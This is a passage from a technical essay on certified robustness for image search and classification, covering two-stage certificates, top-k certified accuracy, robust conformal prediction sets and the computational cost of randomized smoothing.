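The top two results stay the same up to 0.257, but their order stays the same only up to 0.032. A single near-tie anywhere on the list can lose the order certificate. If the gaps followed an exponential distribution, the smallest of ten would on average be a tenth of the mean gap.

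An operator can certify a range of positions instead. In the same photograph, ginseng ranks first or second up to 0.257, and pokeweed ranks third or lower up to 0.348. Such ranges would be enough for most interfaces, where a poisonous plant should stay near the bottom but the order of two harmless ones doesn't matter.

### Carrying a guarantee through two stages

Guaranteeing that the correct item stays first after re-ranking requires two certificates, one that it stays on the short list and one that it ranks first in the final order. When both stages receive the same altered query, both certificates must cover that perturbation, so the guarantee holds only up to the smaller of the two radii.

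The second certificate must also account for changes in the short list. Suppose the correct lamp is A, and the first stage returns lamps A, B and C and keeps A on the list up to a radius of 0.40. The re-ranker scores each lamp separately and puts A first.

| Competitor | First stage keeps it off the list up to | Re-ranker keeps it below A up to | Cannot displace A up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | already on the list | 0.35 | 0.35 |
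| C | already on the list | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| E | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

An operator who certified the re-ranker on the original short list would claim a radius of 0.30. That claim would be wrong, because beyond 0.20 an attack might bring D onto the list and then raise it above A. Requiring the re-ranker to handle the whole catalogue would be safe but would give only 0.10. The right answer is 0.20, since each competitor is harmless as long as at least one stage stops it:

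R = min { r_A, min over competitors i of max(e_i, s_i) }

Here A stays on the short list up to radius r_A, competitor i stays off it up to radius e_i, and the re-ranker ranks i below A up to radius s_i.

A harmful item stays out of the results if either stage excludes it, so the operator may use the larger of the item's two exclusion radii. This does not hold if the platform adds new items directly to the short list, as in Liu and Larson's recommender, because then only the second stage can exclude them.

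The formula assumes that the re-ranker's score for one item does not depend on the other items. A model that scores all the candidates together may score A differently when D replaces C. The operator then needs a proof that an attack cannot change the set of candidates from the first stage, or a proof that covers every list an attack could produce.

Both certificates must use the same threat model. If one covers five altered pixels and the other an l2 length of 0.5, together they cover only changes that meet both limits. Resizing can also give the same change a different length in each stage. Suppose the first stage halves an image's width and height by averaging blocks of four pixels, while the re-ranker reads the full image. A change with a length of 1.0 in the upload has a length of at most 0.5 in the first stage but still 1.0 in the second.

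In a two-stage system, the operator has to count the queries certified at both stages, because the share certified at each stage doesn't determine the share certified at both. If 80% of test queries have a certificate for the first stage and 75% have one for the second, between 55% and 75% have both. Multiplying the two shares gives 60%, but the figures guarantee only 55%. If the certificates rely on sampling, the operator also has to add the two chances of error.

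Sharing an encoder between retrieval and re-ranking would simplify the proof. If both stages use only the same smoothed embedding, one bound on how far that embedding can move covers them both, and Xia and colleagues designed their bound for this kind of reuse. A re-ranker that uses the original pixels needs its own certificate.

Nobody appears to have published a certified figure for a complete image-search pipeline. Even the text methods leave out the first stage. CertDR starts from the 100 candidate documents that an earlier search returned, and RobustMask also certifies only the re-ranking. Neither covers a document that becomes a candidate only because it was attacked.

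## How much protection does a certified top-k figure describe?

A longer list makes a top-k certificate easier to obtain, so certified accuracy rises with k even when the model stays the same. Part of that rise would occur even if the system's candidates did not depend on the image.

### What a fixed list scores

If a system always returns the same k labels, no attack can change its answer. On a test set with c equally common labels, its certified top-k accuracy is k/c at every perturbation size. That is 30% if it returns three of CIFAR-10's ten labels and 0.5% if it returns five of ImageNet's 1,000. When some labels are more common than others, always returning the k most common labels does better than k/c.

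A stricter comparison starts with a system that has a certified first answer and fills the other k − 1 places with fixed labels. If A is its certified top-1 accuracy and the uncertified images are spread evenly over the labels, it reaches about A + (1 − A)(k − 1)/c. The table applies this to the l2 results of Jia and colleagues at a limit of 0.5:

| Dataset | k | Same k labels every time | Certified first answer plus fixed labels | Measured |
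|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 20% | 50.7% | 58.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 30% | 56.2% | 67.2% |
| ImageNet | 3 | 0.3% | 46.7% | 57.8% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 0.5% | 46.8% | 62.8% |

On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rises by 22 points from k = 1 to k = 3, but adding arbitrary labels to the list would produce half of that gain. On ImageNet, adding arbitrary labels accounts for almost none of the gain. The objection that a larger k only makes the test easier is therefore serious for small label sets but weak for large ones.

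### Certified and ordinary accuracy as the list grows

Another check is to ask what share of the correctly listed images also have a certificate. If longer lists only let in more images at the same level of protection, this share would stay constant. The table gives it for the ImageNet results of Zhou and colleagues with a 2% patch:

| k | Correct label on the list, no attack | Share of those certified by CostCert | Share certified by comparing labels in pairs |
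|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.3% | 58% | 58% |
| 2 | 80.2% | 66% | 59% |
| 3 | 84.2% | 71% | 59% |
| 4 | 86.3% | 74% | 59% |
| 5 | 87.7% | 76% | 59% |

With CostCert, the share rises from 58% to 76%. It would rise somewhat even if both accuracies increased by the same number of points, but the gap between them also narrows, from 29.3 points to 21.3.

The last column comes from the same votes and barely changes, so the rise reflects what CostCert can prove rather than a change in the model. Zhou and colleagues ran no attacks, so the share of lists that would survive one could be anywhere between the certified share and 100%.

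A high share is also not enough by itself, because the fixed list scores 100% on this measure at every k, as does a list of all 1,000 labels. The CostCert figures are enough to overcome the objection only because the certified accuracy, 66.4% at k = 5, is far above what a fixed list could reach.

The certified share can also fall as k increases. In Leino and Fredrikson's CIFAR-100 experiments, where the whole set had to be stable, it fell from 59% for top-1 to 51% for relaxed top-5.

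### Where the correct item ends up

An inclusion certificate doesn't prevent an attacker from moving the correct item to the bottom of the list. In web search, people click the top results more often than lower ones, partly because they look at the top results first. Zhou and colleagues suggest that ranking the right product lower may distract shoppers from it, but they didn't test this with shoppers.

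Certified accuracies for several values of k can still limit the damage. If an image has a top-3 certificate but no top-2 certificate, the correct label might fall to third place but no further. The table combines the CostCert results with invented chances that a shopper picks the right product at each position:

| Position | Chance of picking it there (assumed) | Images with the correct label there, no attack | Images where this is the lowest it can fall |
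|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 70.3% | 41.0% |
| 2 | 50% | 9.9% | 11.8% |
| 3 | 40% | 4.0% | 6.6% |
| 4 | 30% | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| 5 | 25% | 1.4% | 2.8% |

On these assumptions, the shopper finds the right product for 64% of photographs without an attack and for at least 43% under one. The shopper's success rate therefore falls by up to a third, while top-5 accuracy falls by about a quarter. An operator who knew only the certified top-5 figure would have to assume that the right product was always in fifth place, and could promise only 17%. Publishing the certified accuracy for every k up to the length of the list is therefore much more useful than publishing one number.

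The calculation assumes that the shopper's choice depends only on position, but the attacker can also influence which products appear beside the right one. Suppose that, for one position of a 32-pixel patch, ginseng has 150 votes outside the patch, codonopsis has 20, and four other harmless roots have one each. The attacker controls 50 votes and gives 21 to pokeweed, 21 to another poisonous root, and eight to a third. Ginseng is certain to stay first, but the poisonous roots take second, third and fifth place. If the shopper doubts the first answer, most of the alternatives are poisonous.

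The loss of rank would not affect a second model that ignores the order of the list, but that model could still choose a planted candidate, and the attacker has k − 1 places to put one.

### Choosing k

The last two columns of the shopper table also show how much accuracy each additional place adds. The fifth place adds 1.4 points without an attack and 2.8 points under attack. An operator who chooses k from ordinary accuracy will therefore tend to choose too short a list. For example, an operator who adds places as long as each gains at least four points would choose three places using the accuracy without an attack, but four using the accuracy under attack.

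The reader's patience and the need to keep harmful labels out set an upper limit.

The average list length needed for a certificate is a poor guide to choosing k. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, PatchGuard needed an average of 199 labels per ImageNet image with a 16-pixel patch. The average would be about the same if four in five images needed only a few labels and the rest needed all 1,000, so it is not a good reason to set k at 199.

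In the method of Jia and colleagues, trying several values of k doesn't increase the chance of error if the label is fixed beforehand, because the radii for every k follow from the same confidence bounds on the label probabilities.

### Sets whose length varies

With a fixed k, a system returns as many candidates for an easy photograph as for a hard one. Conformal prediction lets the number of candidates vary. The operator chooses a coverage target, such as 90%, and the method returns sets that contain the correct label for at least that share of future images on average, provided those images come from the same source as a labelled calibration set.

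The method gives each label a score for each image, with higher scores for labels that fit worse. A simple score is one minus the probability that the model assigns to the label. Suppose the calibration set has 99 images. The operator computes the score of each image's correct label and takes the 90th lowest as the threshold. For a new image, the correct label's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when added to those 99 scores, so it is at or below the threshold at least 90% of the time.

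If the threshold is 0.93, the system returns every label to which the model gives at least 7%. A clear photograph of a teapot might then get one label, and a blurred photograph of a hound might get six.

An attack breaks this argument because it raises the correct label's score on the new image but leaves the calibration scores unchanged. In 2022, Gendler and colleagues introduced Randomized Smoothed Conformal Prediction (RSCP) to handle such attacks. It averages the score over noisy copies of the image and applies Φ⁻¹ to the average. A perturbation of length r can then raise the result by at most r/σ, so the operator raises the threshold by the same amount. With r = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, a threshold of 0.90 on the original scale becomes 0.963. The set then includes every label with an average probability of at least 3.7%, instead of 10%.

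### The correction and its price

*Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (Yan, Romano and Weng, 2024) identified and repaired a flaw in the original RSCP guarantee, which made no allowance for sampling error even though the average over noisy copies has to be estimated by sampling. Adding an allowance afterwards is difficult because the threshold depends on every calibration image. With 10,000 images and 99.9% confidence in each estimate, the chance that all the estimates hold is about 1 in 22,000.

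Yan and colleagues use the estimated average itself as the score, so the calibration step needs no correction. Only the new image needs allowances for error, one for its original form and one for its altered form. With 256 noisy copies and a 0.1% chance of error, each allowance is 0.116, which is large for a score between 0 and 1. When r/σ = 0.5, their formula admits every label if the calibrated threshold is above about 0.64.

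The corrected method did in fact return every label for every image. To shorten the sets, the team reshaped the scores so that fewer of them lay close to the threshold. They also trained a network for the purpose on CIFAR-100 and used a tighter error bound on ImageNet. The average set sizes at 90% coverage were:

| Dataset | l2 limit | Corrected RSCP | Best with the same score |
|---|---|---|---|
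| CIFAR-10 | 0.125 | 10 | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.125 | 100 | 18.3 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 1,000 | 59.1 |

*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that the reshaping is not guaranteed to shorten the sets and depends on how well a further sample of images represents the calibration set. Even when the reshaping works, 59 candidates are too many for a shopper, though a second model could re-rank them. Using more copies also shortens the sets. On CIFAR-10, going from 256 copies to 4,096 reduced the average set from 2.3 labels to 1.8.

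### Robust sets from one noisy copy

More recent work has reduced the computation. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) presents BinCP, which replaces the average score with a quantile. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, reduced the computation further by using one noisy copy per image. They report sets about the same size as those BinCP produces with 70 to 110 copies.

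Their method, RCP1, adds noise once to each calibration image and once to the new image, then runs ordinary conformal prediction with a higher target. The target has to be high enough that coverage is still sufficient after the largest drop an attack can cause. For 90% coverage under attack with σ = 0.5, this means

Φ(Φ⁻¹(target) − r/0.5) ≥ 0.90

which gives a target of 96.3% at r = 0.25 and 98.9% at r = 0.5. The familiar smoothing bound applies to each image's own chance of coverage. Because the bound is a convex function of that chance, it also holds for the average over images. The noise must be fresh, since an attacker who knows the exact noise can break the guarantee.

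Other designs use Lipschitz-bounded networks to limit how fast the score can change, or treat the attacker and defender as players in a game, according to the network security paper *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026).

### Average coverage and a certificate for one image

Conformal coverage is an average over images, so it can hide large differences between them. Suppose 80% of the photographs sent to a herb app show common plants and 20% show rare ones. If the set contains the right name for 97% of the common-plant photographs and 62% of the rare-plant ones, the average is 90%, which meets a 90% guarantee. A user with a rare plant has much less protection than that, and nothing in the guarantee identifies her photograph as risky.

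*Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) notes that guaranteeing coverage for each individual input is impossible without strong assumptions. It also considers attackers with other aims, such as attacking only some of the labels or making the sets longer. Longer sets can be useless even if they contain the right answer, for example when a set lists 400 candidates for a single herb.

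A top-k certificate applies to one label on one image, and a given image may not have one. At a certified top-5 accuracy of 62.8%, the other 37.2% of test images have no proof that the correct label stays in the top five. Robust conformal prediction reaches 90% coverage by lengthening the candidate list until it contains the correct label for enough images. The two percentages measure different things, so they don't show which method is better.

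The difference matters most when the attacker chooses the original image. In photo-to-product search, honest shoppers take the photos, so it's reasonable to assume the photos resemble the calibration set. But a merchant who uploads product pictures can look for originals on which the method does badly, and an average over ordinary images doesn't protect against that. A certificate for a particular image still holds, apart from its small chance of sampling error.

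### Certifying without the correct label

An operator who doesn't know the correct label can still compute a radius for every label on the list. With CostCert, the operator does this by treating each returned label in turn as the correct one.

A sampling-based method that used the same noisy copies to choose labels and to certify them would favour labels that did well by chance in that sample. The usual solution is to use separate copies. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) use 50 copies to choose the first answer and 1,950 to certify it.

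Their ImageNet results also show how often certified answers are wrong. At an l2 limit of 0.14, the smoothed ResNet-50's first answer was certified for 70.1% of images but both certified and correct for only 56.1%, so one in five certified answers was wrong. For a vision transformer at a limit of 0.5, one in four was wrong. An interface that marks certified answers as "verified" would mislead users about whether those answers are correct.

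The received image may already be altered, but if a returned label's certified radius at that image is larger than the attacker's change, the label was also on the original image's list. Zargarbashi and colleagues express this with an inverse ball, the set of all originals from which the received input could have come. For l2 changes, the inverse ball has the same shape as the set of inputs the attacker can produce from an original, but for text the two can differ. If an attacker may insert words, the defender has to consider every text that can be made by deleting words from the received one.

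To know how many images will keep a useful certificate after an attack, the operator needs to count the original images certified at a larger radius. With exact label probabilities, a perturbation of length r reduces a label's smoothing radius by at most r. An image whose correct label has a radius above 0.5 will therefore still have one above 0.25 after any attack of length 0.25. By this calculation, roughly 62.8% of images, the share certified at 0.5, would keep both the correct label and a certified radius of 0.25 after such an attack.

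### Thousands of runs for each image

Certifying an image with 100,000 noisy copies takes nearly two minutes, so one graphics card can certify about 800 images a day. Fewer copies are often enough. If the correct label appears on 60% of the copies, with σ = 0.5 and k = 5, the BinoCP formula gives a radius of about 0.60 with 100,000 copies and 0.57 with 2,000, so the operator can cut computation by 98% with little reduction in the radius. The radius shrinks more for procedures that estimate the probabilities of all 1,000 labels.

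Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce the cost further with a proxy, a cheap test that stands in for the certificate. It adds noise to the image once and approves the answer if the model's confidence exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, they run the full certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled images and check how often the proxy would approve an image that the certificate rejects. On ImageNet at an l2 limit of 0.14, with an allowed error rate of 5%, the results were:

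| Method | Images certified or approved | Model runs per image |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | 70.1% | 2,000 |
| Proxy alone | 56.1% | 51 |
| Proxy, then smoothing for the images it rejects | 72.4% | 829 |

The proxy uses most of its 51 runs to choose the answer. At a limit of 0.5, it certified 29% of images, compared with 54.7% for smoothing.

The proxy's guarantee is again an average. It allows up to 5% of all inputs to be approved even though an attack has changed their answer. When the proxy approves 56% of inputs, that could be up to 9% of the approved ones. The measured estimate of this error was 2.3%. The team warns that the rate can exceed 5% in rare classes and suggests the method for uses that can tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets. They tested only the first answer, but the calibration needs just a yes-or-no certificate, so a top-k version looks feasible.

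The right fallback for a rejected image depends on the use. A shopping app can show an uncertified list, because the list may well be right and a bad one does the shopper little harm. A weapon-detection filter needs a stricter rule, such as sending the image to a person.

Even a small failure probability can produce many wrong certificates when a system is used often. If a service certifies a million images a day and each certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, it could issue up to 1,000 wrong certificates daily. An attacker could also submit the same picture repeatedly until the random noise produces a wrong certificate. After 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one could be as high as 63%.

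### Cropping, rotation and other changes

A change can look harmless and still fall outside a pixel-based certificate. In a photograph 224 pixels square that is black on the left and white on the right, moving the edge one pixel to the left turns a column of 224 pixels from black to white. The l2 length of that change is √(224 × 3), or 25.9, which is 52 times the usual limit of 0.5. The change also far exceeds a limit of five altered pixels.

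A patch certificate based on vertical strips would cover this one column. But an ordinary photograph has edges everywhere, and a small shift, crop or rotation moves all of them. The network may handle such changes well in practice, but this has to be tested separately, and a proof requires a certificate designed for such changes.

The system's own cropping can also undermine a certificate. If the software always cuts away the same border before classification, it can only remove part of the attacker's perturbation, and the certificate still holds. If it first locates the product and then crops around it, a small perturbation might shift the crop and change the classifier's input by far more than the certified limit. The operator then has to certify the locating step too, or use a fixed crop.
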